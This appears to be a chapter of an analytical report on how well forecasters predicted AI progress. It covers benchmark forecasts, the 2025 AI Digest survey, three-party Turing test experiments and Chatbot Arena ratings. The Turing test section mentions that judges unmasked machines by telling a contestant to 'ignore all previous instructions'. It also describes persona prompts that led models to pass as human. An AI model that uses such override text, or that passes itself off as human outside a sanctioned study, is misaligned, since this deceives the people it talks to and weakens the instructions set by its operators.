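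The 172 questions covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. Four of those that now have answers concern tests of AI: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH and MMLU also appeared in the forecasting contest of 2021. QuALITY is a reading test with multiple-choice questions about long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the results.

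| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad, gold standard | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, even though Minerva had broken the MATH record four months before forecasting closed. ChatGPT was released a month after the close.

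How bad a miss this is depends on whether the four results had a common cause. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening was about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If a single advance in language models was enough to produce all of them, the chance could have been as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The right figure for each group must lie somewhere between these two extremes. Even at 2.3%, the superforecasters missed badly for people whose reputation rests on accuracy, but at 8.6% the experts' miss would not be very remarkable.

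Both groups were least surprised by the result on QuALITY, the test closest to everyday language. The experts had given that result a probability close to 50%. The biggest surprise was in mathematics, where the researchers AI Impacts had polled a few months earlier seem to have expected faster progress. Their median date for a machine matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 2027. The Putnam is a different contest, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that not everyone shared the superforecasters' scepticism in 2022.

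Over all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so the experts' advantage on AI does not show that they were better forecasters. The experts on climate technology overestimated progress by even more than the superforecasters did. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. If experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, their forecasts will be more accurate in fields that do advance quickly, as AI did.

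The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, a no-change forecast and an extrapolation of the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, so these results should not be taken as a finding about AI. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. A no-change forecast would have done badly on MATH, as it did in the 2021 contest.

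The AI Progress tournament on Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, had shown a similar split between subjects. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Overall, the crowd's forecasts were biased neither high nor low, but they underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their average logarithmic score, measured against a forecast that spreads the probability evenly, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for questions of the same type across the whole site (higher is better). Either AI was harder to forecast than the site's usual subjects or the questions attracted less effort, despite the prize money.

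By 2022, then, crowds of several kinds had underestimated benchmark scores. They had no such general bias about the rest of AI.

### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast how capable AI would be a year later. Epoch AI, which analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, counts 421 respondents. Five of the questions were about the best score on a benchmark. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised some of the starting scores. The table gives these later scores in brackets. Skill is measured as before, with the later starting score as the no-change forecast.

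| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
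| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

These are good forecasts. They beat the no-change forecast on all five benchmarks and missed badly only on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to be slow to report high scores on a cybersecurity test, because such scores would bring scrutiny. The median was too high on SWE-bench Verified, so the errors went in both directions. About a third of respondents also gave an optional 80% credible interval. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of those intervals contained the result, which is close to the intended 80%.

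The forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by chance, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before o3 was about 30% too low, and the median made after it about 10% too high. Of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 answered before o3 and 275 after. Pooling the two groups gives 40%, which is almost exactly right and closer than either group's median.

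The results are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench figure covers five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested some of the newest models on the benchmark. OSWorld's operators changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

The same people forecast revenue much less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. One cause was that the survey gave them an outdated figure of $4.7 billion for current revenue, based on OpenAI's figure for August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Their forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still more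 than a quarter too low. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. So they underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated public worry about it.

### Who answered the 2025 survey

The 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey involved very different people, so comparing them does not show that forecasters had learned from earlier mistakes. AI Digest recruited the 2025 respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of all respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, above 10%.

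Respondents to the AI Digest survey also expected advanced AI unusually soon. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. AI Impacts asked researchers nearly the same question in December 2024, around the time of the AI Digest survey, and got 2042. Wording may explain some of the twelve-year gap. To Epoch AI, AI Digest's definition seems to include physical tasks, while the AI Futures Project describes it as covering cognitive ones. Nobody asked the AI Impacts researchers to forecast the five benchmarks, so the survey can't show whether they would have done as well.

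The data don't support the idea that the AI Digest respondents did well because they expected fast progress. Those who expected machines to do everything by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, and the small difference favoured the later group. The good benchmark forecasts therefore lend little support to 2030 itself. The AI Futures Project suggests that the respondents' accuracy would "naively" mean the world is roughly on track for the group's median date, but respondents with later dates could make the same argument for theirs.

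The forecasts also covered different lengths of time. In the 2025 survey, people looked one year ahead, and many had seen a major new model just before they answered. The tournament's participants looked up to three years ahead, from a point just before ChatGPT's release, so their longer forecasts were likely to be worse.

### Have forecasters caught up?

The best evidence on later expert opinion comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters, who answer new questions every month. Members of the public answer too.

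The experts' forecasts were still too low at the end of 2025. In the round that ran from 20 November to 20 December, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, apparently five years ahead of the forecast.

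However, a reader of the institute's report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each of the previous four leaders had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and a lucky run is more likely when many models compete for the record. The forecast was probably too low, but one score isn't enough to establish that it was too low by five years.

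The panel's next near-term forecast became outdated just as quickly. In a survey held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon, this time at 80% success on software tasks. The record was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The record had more than doubled less than three weeks after the survey opened, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

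The panel's long-range dates have stayed much later than those of the AI Digest respondents. The institute asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system on sale would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it comes, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Because these dates assume that agreement comes, the expert figures imply only about a 40% chance of it by 2050 (half of 80%).

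Answers to a question about what a panel will agree on are easy to misreport. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the LEAP panel, it described answers to a question about future scenarios as the probabilities of those scenarios. A commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the respondents had not given probabilities, since someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote doesn't necessarily think the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute changed the wording of its report.

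The panel does have one advantage over the other exercises: the same people can answer the same question twice, so a change in the average can't come from surveying different people. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

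It is unclear whether forecasters in general have caught up with progress, but the latest evidence suggests that the institute's expert panel has not. The AI Digest group's forecasts for 2025 were nearly right, but the panel made forecasts at the end of that year and in the following spring, and within weeks results had again passed them or come close. The two groups forecast different benchmarks at different times, so the difference in accuracy could come from the people, the benchmarks or the timing. Separating these explanations would require several groups to forecast the same scores on the same day, year after year.

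AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026 and asked about benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion at the end of 2026, so its forecasts are not yet due. It will add a second year of forecasts from a similar group of volunteers, but not from AI researchers at large. Another year of strong progress in programming and mathematics would also be weak evidence about conversation, because none of the benchmarks in the tournament, the 2025 survey or the two panel rounds requires a machine to keep up an exchange with a person, as the phone-banking task of 2016 did.

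## Did machines pass for human in conversation when forecasters expected?

A machine that tries to pass for human has to keep up a conversation with a judge who is trying to identify it as a machine. Forecasts of when one would succeed go back to 1950, when Alan Turing's paper introduced what people now call the Turing test.

### What Turing forecast

In the three-party Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine at the same time and must say which is the human. Turing first described the game with a woman and a man who pretends to be a woman, then replaced the man with a machine and the woman with a human.

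Turing forecast in 1950 that by about 2000, computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. The judge would therefore pick the machine as the human in at least 30% of rounds, a share called the machine's win rate.

Turing's 70% figure was a prediction about the state of computing around 2000, separate from his criterion for passing, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues point out in *Who are you?* (2026). The criterion was whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man imitating a woman. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) played that original version with 37 judges, and 16 of them (43%) picked out the man. That is statistically no different from guessing, so 50% is a reasonable stricter standard.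 A machine that wins 36% of rounds fulfils Turing's forecast, because judges are right only 64% of the time, but fails the stricter standard.

Temtsin and colleagues note that Turing also gave a much later date in 1952, when he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed his test, which means 2052 at the earliest. The two forecasts are compatible if he thought fooling an average judge three times in ten was far easier than making judges do no better than chance.

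In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test, based on the 70% figure. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that the organisers had mistaken a prediction for a scoring rule. That is a good objection to the claim that Goostman passed, but 70% is the right figure for checking the 1950 forecast. Copeland's other objection matters more here. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges may have excused replies they would have held against an adult.

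Language models did better, at first in an easier version of the test. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one contestant and decides whether it is human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran one online in October 2023, and judges rated their best version of GPT-4 human in 49.7% of chats. But they rated real people human only 66% of the time. Judges in a two-party test can be too suspicious or too trusting of everyone. A three-party test reduces this problem because the judge knows that exactly one of the two contestants is human and can compare them. In that version, judges correctly identified language models of that period more than 90% of the time.

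### The three-party experiments in San Diego

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes two experiments with five-minute rounds, one with 126 psychology students in San Diego and one with 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human contestant. The judge chatted with the human and the machine side by side in something like an ordinary messaging app. Software delayed the machine's replies for a time that depended on message length, so speed did not give the machine away. The typical chat had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

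The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen gave each language model a basic prompt with background such as recent news and instructions that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. They also tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 with a persona prompt, which instructed the model to adopt the character and writing style of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this prompt and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models.

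The table gives each system's win rate and compares the overall figure with both standards.

| System | Students | Online | Overall | Turing's forecast (30%) | Stricter standard (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | met | met |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | met | met |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | met | not met |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | met | not met |
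| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | not met | not met |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not met | not met |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona, judges picked it as the human over a real person almost three times in four. This is more surprising than a tie, because the judges would have done better by guessing. According to the paper, this happened because judges compare each contestant with their ideas of a human and a machine, and GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a human better than many humans did. The human contestants were not told to play a slangy introvert, and might have done better if they had been.

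The evidence that the same two models met Turing's forecast without the persona is weaker than the overall figures suggest. Both fell below 30% among the students and exceeded it overall only because of the online group's results. GPT-4.5 also played only 141 rounds without the persona, so the 95% interval around its 36% is roughly 28% to 43%. Its true rate was probably above 30%, but it could have been just below.

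The students judged every system more accurately than the online group did. They asked more logic and mathematics questions and could quiz fellow students about campus slang and lunch spots, but they also did better with nearly every other line of questioning. Few people in either group used chess problems and arithmetic, as Turing had imagined. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the contestant to ignore all previous instructions, though better judges may have been more likely to try these tactics. Contestants who didn't know something were also more likely to be human.

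### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Turing specified five minutes, which gives a judge little time to follow up a suspicion. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third experiment with 205 people from Prolific, in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes and the typical chat had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its rounds, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models met both standards in these longer games.

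Extra time may still have helped the judges a little. Among participants from Prolific, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona won 65% of the five-minute rounds and 56% of the 15-minute ones, while ELIZA fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but both are in the expected direction, and judges in the five-minute experiments also identified LLaMa-3.1 as a machine more often in longer games. GPT-5's 59% is lower than GPT-4.5's 76%, but the model and the time limit both changed, so we can't tell which caused the difference.

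### A Finnish test that its designers expected the machine to fail

English dominates the text that language models learn from, and the San Diego experiments used American judges. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) ran a three-party test in Finnish and preregistered the prediction that judges would identify the machine more often than chance. They expected this because models have much less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard. Also, in an earlier version of the game without machines, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had trouble passing as majority Finns.

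Every participant was both a judge and a human contestant. Judges sent each question to both contestants, saw the two answers together, and had to ask at least three questions before deciding. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes, though judges asked only about five questions on average. The machine was ChatGPT 5.2. Of the 36 judges who finished, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 mistook the machine for the human, and 3 were too uncertain to count either way.

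The designers summarised this with an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means that every judge was right, −1 that every judge was wrong, and 0 that they did no better than guessing. The ratio here was (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03. This is not significantly different from zero, so the model passed under the preregistered rule, contrary to the prediction that it would fail.

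However, "not significantly different from chance" is a much weaker claim than "equal to chance". The judges' individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.97, so the standard error of the average is 0.97 ÷ √36, or 0.16. With 36 games, the 95% interval extends 2.03 standard errors either side of the average, from −0.30 to 0.36. If an undecided judge counts as half right, an average of *r* corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + *r*) ÷ 2, so the interval runs from 35% to 68%. The result is therefore compatible both with judges who usually chose wrongly and with judges who could usually pick out the human.

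This kind of pass is easier in a small experiment, because fewer games give a wider interval, which is more likely to include 50%, the rate expected from guessing. If Finnish judges could really identify the human 65% of the time, a test of this size would miss it about half the time. To show that judges do about as well as guessing would, a researcher has to choose a margin beforehand, such as five percentage points either side of 50%, and show that the whole interval lies inside it. That would take at least 360 games. Turing's forecast is easier to check with so few games, because even the top of the interval, 68%, is below his 70%.

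Some of the San Diego results have the same weakness. Jones and Bergen describe GPT-4.5 without the persona as indistinguishable from humans in the online group because it won 32 of 76 rounds (42%). The interval around that rate is about 31% to 53%, so a real disadvantage is at least as likely as none. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't depend on this reasoning, because its interval is entirely above 50%.

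### The test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues had got a very different result with a language model. Besides the man-and-woman game, they ran 37 games between a human and GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The judge sat alone in a room with a laptop for each contestant and took as long as they liked, typically 12 minutes. All but one of the 37 judges identified the machine, giving it a win rate of 3%, far below both standards.

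The researchers attribute the better results that others had reported to time limits, but their own data give this little support. Games of different lengths were equally likely to end in a correct identification, although with only one wrong answer the data could hardly show an effect of length. The Finnish games also had no time limit, and the machine did far better in them.

The model and its instructions seem a more likely cause. GPT-4-Turbo's prompt required it to answer formally in at most two sentences, rarely ask a question back, and make frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. The prompt also required a pause before each answer, which a language model can't produce unless the software around it adds the delay. In San Diego, changing only the prompt took GPT-4.5 from 36% to 73%, so a bad prompt could explain much of the difference. One failure with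 an older model is therefore weak evidence about newer ones, as Temtsin and colleagues recognise when they call for regular re-testing.

### Do the critics' objections hold up?

The San Diego results first appeared in March 2025, before the 15-minute experiment. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called them less impressive than they seemed and credited the philosopher Toby Ord with spotting the problems in the fine print. Marcus thought the test was too easy, because a machine that fools people for a few minutes might not fool a trained judge for hours. He also objected that the model needed coaching to play its part, and he called the whole exercise "a test of human gullibility, not a test of intelligence".

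Later experiments only partly answer the objection that the chats were too short. Two models passed for human in 15-minute chats, and ChatGPT 5.2 did so in games of half an hour or more, but those games included only a handful of questions. In a two-hour interview, a judge could return to an earlier answer, look for contradictions and try dozens of traps. None of these experiments comes close to that, and the small drop in performance between five and 15 minutes is a reason not to assume that the results would hold over two hours.

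The evidence on untrained judges is mixed. People who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, were no better at the San Diego game than anyone else, but familiarity isn't the same as training. In the forum discussion *large language models pass the turing test*, one commenter tried the public version of the game and asked both contestants how many words were in the question, which had nine. The machine said eight and, when challenged, claimed to have recounted and said eight again. The human got it right and sounded annoyed. A judge with a stock of such questions might do much better than average, at least until newer models could count correctly.

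Machine-written chat also contains signs that a trained judge could look for. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick out the human in 557 pairs of chats from the five-minute experiments. The original judges had been right on 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical traces of machine writing, was right on 89%, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 on 78%. When the machines used the persona, Claude's accuracy fell to 59% and the human judges' to 40%, but GPTZero's barely changed. The detectors may have had an advantage because they are newer than the models they were judging and may have seen similar text in training.

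Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, point out that judges may fail to spot a machine either because its text no longer differs from human text or because they miss the difference. They used more than 3,800 human judges to compare people's written answers to questions about short stories with answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5. The judges could still tell GPT-5's answers from human ones slightly more often than chance, though less well than they could with GPT-4's. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors sorted GPT-5's answers from human ones with over 92% accuracy. These were single answers, not conversations, but like the transcripts from San Diego, they show that machines still write differently from people and that most people don't notice. It is unknown whether training would teach them to notice. Jones and Bergen list tests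 of expert judges, prizes for accuracy and practice with feedback among the experiments still to be done.

The coaching objection was strong in 2025. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen himself says that the models could appear human but were not as good at working out what that would take. Marcus overstates the point when he says that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona, because the gap was two percentage points, which is well within chance. The objection is weaker against the Finnish experiment, in which Segersven and Henttonen wrote no persona. They described the experiment to the model in a few sentences and asked it to suggest a prompt, and it invented a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. The machine still played a character, but no human had devised it. The researchers did help in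 one way, by telling the model how long the human's answer was each time so that its own would match, and they don't know how much difference this made.

As for gullibility, careless judges would choose at random and give every machine a win rate near 50%. ELIZA's win rates were only 23% and 17%, so most judges were paying attention. Many judges who chose ELIZA had a reason, such as that an AI would not be so rude. The Finnish judges made a similar mistake. They treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges, and were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. These judges were relying on an outdated idea of how machines write, which is more specific than gullibility and easier to correct. A machine's win rate could therefore fall as the public learns, even if the machine stays the same.

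Marcus is right that these tests don't measure intelligence, and Jones and Bergen largely agree, preferring to call them tests of humanlikeness. But Turing's forecast was about average judges and five-minute conversations, and in 1952 he specified that the judges should not be experts on machines. He also expected someone to program the computer for the game, and a persona prompt is a way of doing that. The objections about judges, time and coaching are therefore good reasons to doubt that a machine would pass a harder test, but not to doubt that his forecast has come true.

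### The two-hour test

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor sets a harder test, due by the end of 2029. Each of three judges interviews each of four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. A committee picks the judges and can choose experts. Kurzweil's rules allow every candidate, human or machine, to invent a life history, so the computer may use a persona.

Even a computer that imitated humans perfectly would often fail the rule that its median rank must at least equal that of two of the three humans. The judges couldn't tell the candidates apart, so they would rank all four at random, and the computer would have a 9 in 16 chance, or 56%, of meeting this rule in one trial.

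The outcome also depends heavily on how many trials the computer must pass, which the rules leave open. If one is enough, the perfect imitator would have about a 92% chance of meeting the ranking rule at least once in three trials. If it must pass all three, the chance falls to 18%. Its chances of passing are lower still, because it must also convince two judges in the same trial. The committee's decision on this could therefore affect the outcome as much as the quality of the machine does.

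Forecasters disagree widely about this bet. The 85% chance on Barnett's Metaculus question in October 2025 came from 525 forecasters. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two markets on the same bet in November 2025, at 52% and 55%. The gap of about 30 points suggests that neither site's estimate deserves much confidence.

Metaculus has a separate question about a harder test, in which knowledgeable judges try to unmask the machine. In a related Metaculus question, copied on Longterm Wiki, "adversarial" means that judges ask difficult questions designed to favour the humans. In February 2025 the median date on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 4 December 2028. By October it had moved five months later, to 10 May 2029, even though the San Diego results had come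 out in between under the headline that language models pass the Turing test. Some drift is normal when time passes without the event, but the forecasters evidently didn't think that fooling a student for five minutes was much evidence that a machine could fool an expert for hours.

### How early or late were the results?

Turing's 1950 forecast came true late on every reading of the evidence, but how late depends on what counts as his game. The first three-party results that clearly meet it appeared in March 2025, about 25 years after his date. One of the models that met it, LLaMa-3.1, dates from 2024, so someone could have shown it a little sooner. Accepting two-party tests could move the date to October 2023, and accepting Goostman could move it to 2014.

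Nobody can settle what Turing's 1952 forecast required, because he proposed a jury for that version of the test but gave no time limit or pass mark. If a machine passes when judges do no better than guessing in a short chat, one passed in 2025, at least 27 years earlier than he expected. If he meant a longer and more searching examination, the forecast is still open.

| Forecast | Expected | Result so far | Verdict |
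|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: average judges right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | about 2000 | met in a three-party test in 2025 | about 25 years late (14 if Goostman counts) |
| Turing, 1952: a machine passes his test | 2052 or later | judges no better than guessing in five-minute chats in 2025 | at least 27 years early, or still open |
| Segersven and Henttonen: ChatGPT 5.2 fails in Finnish | May 2026 | passed by the rule set in advance, in 36 games | better than forecast |
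| Kurzweil: a computer passes the two-hour test | by the end of 2029 | no result yet | open |
| Metaculus: a long, informed, adversarial test | May 2029 (median in October 2025) | no result yet | open |

The Finnish prediction is the only one of the five that specialists made with access to current models, and it was too pessimistic. It covered a single experiment a few weeks ahead, which had too few games to show how far off the prediction was. The Kurzweil and Metaculus forecasts both fall due around 2029. A machine that passes in 2028 would be on time for Kurzweil and only slightly early for Metaculus, whose forecasters already give a one-in-four chance of a date before November 2026.

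## What do users' votes between chatbots say about progress?

Most people want a chatbot to give good answers rather than pass for human. Since 2023, visitors to a public website have voted on which of two chatbots gives the better answer. The research group LMSYS opened the site as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, LMArena, and is now called Arena. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models in its ranking for everyday chat.

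### From a vote to a rating

On LMArena, a visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two models it picks, side by side, as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Contrary Research notes that it leaves out any vote cast after the reveal. Visitors therefore can't vote by reputation unless they trick a model into naming itself. The operators filter out conversations in which visitors try this, which account for less than 4% of votes according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

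Users' votes carry some information about chatbot quality. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared visitors' votes with those of expert raters and found good agreement.

The operators turn the votes into a preference rating for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula. If *D* is A's rating minus B's, then

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

If two chatbots' ratings differ by 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so the higher-rated chatbot should win 1 ÷ 1.56 of the votes, or 64%. A gap of 300 points gives 85%, and 400 points gives ten-to-one odds, or 91%. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking by 7 points, so it should beat the runner-up in 51% of votes.

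A computer finds the ratings whose predicted win rates best fit all the recorded votes. These ratings can compare two models even if no user has voted between them. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should be about 200 points above C and should win 76% of their votes. That prediction can fail, for example if C is good at what A does badly.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the first published ranking, used the Elo system from chess instead. Elo adjusts two ratings after every contest, so the same votes in a different order give different ratings. LMSYS switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. LMArena's current program, published as *Arena-Rank*, also gives extra weight to votes on models that appear rarely.

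### Can a rating from 2024 be compared with one from 2026?

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so, as *Polyrating* (2024) points out, adding the same number to every rating leaves the fit unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose the level of the scale. A copy of the ranking on AITNT News (2025) gives Mixtral 8x7B 1,114 points with no margin of error, which suggests that the operators fixed its rating and measured the others from there.

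We can subtract a 2024 rating from a 2026 one only if the scale's baseline and the fitting method have stayed the same. Voters must also have compared old models with new ones often enough, either directly or through models in between. And voters in 2026 must judge the same pair of models about as voters in 2024 did, on similar prompts.

These are the top published ratings on six dates. Three come from Good Judgment Open forecasting questions that quote the ranking, and the December 2025 rating comes from a copy of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025).

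| Date | Top model | Published rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 1,169 |
| 8 May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) | 1,258 |
| 5 December 2024 | ChatGPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 1,366 |
| 21 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 1,446 |
| 5 December 2025 | a Google model, probably Gemini 3 Pro | 1,491 |
| 22 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 |

The 358-point difference between the first and last ratings can't be read as a gain, because the first comes from the Elo system. The later ratings aren't on one scale either. GPT-4 Turbo led in May 2024 with 1,258 points. In November 2026 the same dated version ranked 264th, above Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, so its rating had risen by at least 47 points although the model hadn't changed.

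The operators may have re-anchored the scale by moving every rating up, or changes of method may have raised GPT-4 Turbo relative to other models. Arena's changelog starts in July 2025 and has no entry about re-anchoring up to October 2026, so any re-anchoring probably happened before July 2025. The operators certainly made one change of method, which was to make the version of the ranking that adjusts for writing style the default. A copy of the ranking from early 2025 on Hugging Face shows that version as a separate column, and it was the default by August 2025.

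Comparing two models within one edition of the ranking is safer, because any constant added to all the ratings cancels out. In the November 2026 edition, Gemini 4 Carbon was at most 222 points above GPT-4 Turbo, the leader two and a half years earlier, which is a gain of at most about 87 points a year. With that gap, Gemini 4 Carbon should win at most 78% of votes against GPT-4 Turbo. Subtracting ratings published in different editions would have given a gain of 106 points a year.

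The same check works for the past year. Gemini 3 Pro joined the ranking in November 2025. A year later it was in 24th place, below a model with 1,493 points, so the new leader was at least 34 points ahead of it. This agrees well with the 36-point difference between the published top ratings. With a gap of that size, the best chatbot of late 2026 beats the best of a year earlier in about 55% of votes.

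*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) avoided the problem for an earlier period by fitting one set of ratings to about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The average rating of the models on the site rose by 245 points in those 15 months. A typical model from August 2024 should therefore score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. The rating of the best model may have risen by a different amount.

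The published ratings suggest that progress has slowed. They rose by 80 points in the five and a half months to May 2025, but by 36 in the latest year. Some of the earlier rise may come from the change of method. Large improvements can also produce small gaps in the ratings. If someone asks for a birthday message and both chatbots write a good one, the vote is close to random however capable the models are. Arena found that its "expert" prompts separate models more clearly, but these make up only 5.5% of the total.

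### Length, formatting and flattery

Voters may prefer an answer for its appearance. LMSYS (2024) illustrates this with two imaginary models, one accurate but terse and the other less accurate but long and attractively formatted. The plain rating can't show how much of the second model's success comes from its style.

LMSYS adjusts for this with style control, which adds features such as the difference in length to the formula. Length then gets its own rating, separate from the chatbots' ratings. Suppose chatbot A is 60 points better than chatbot B when their answers are equally long, and A's usual extra length adds another 40 points. The total gap is 100 points, so the formula predicts that A will win 64% of the time. The style-controlled ranking counts only the 60 points, which correspond to a 59% win rate.

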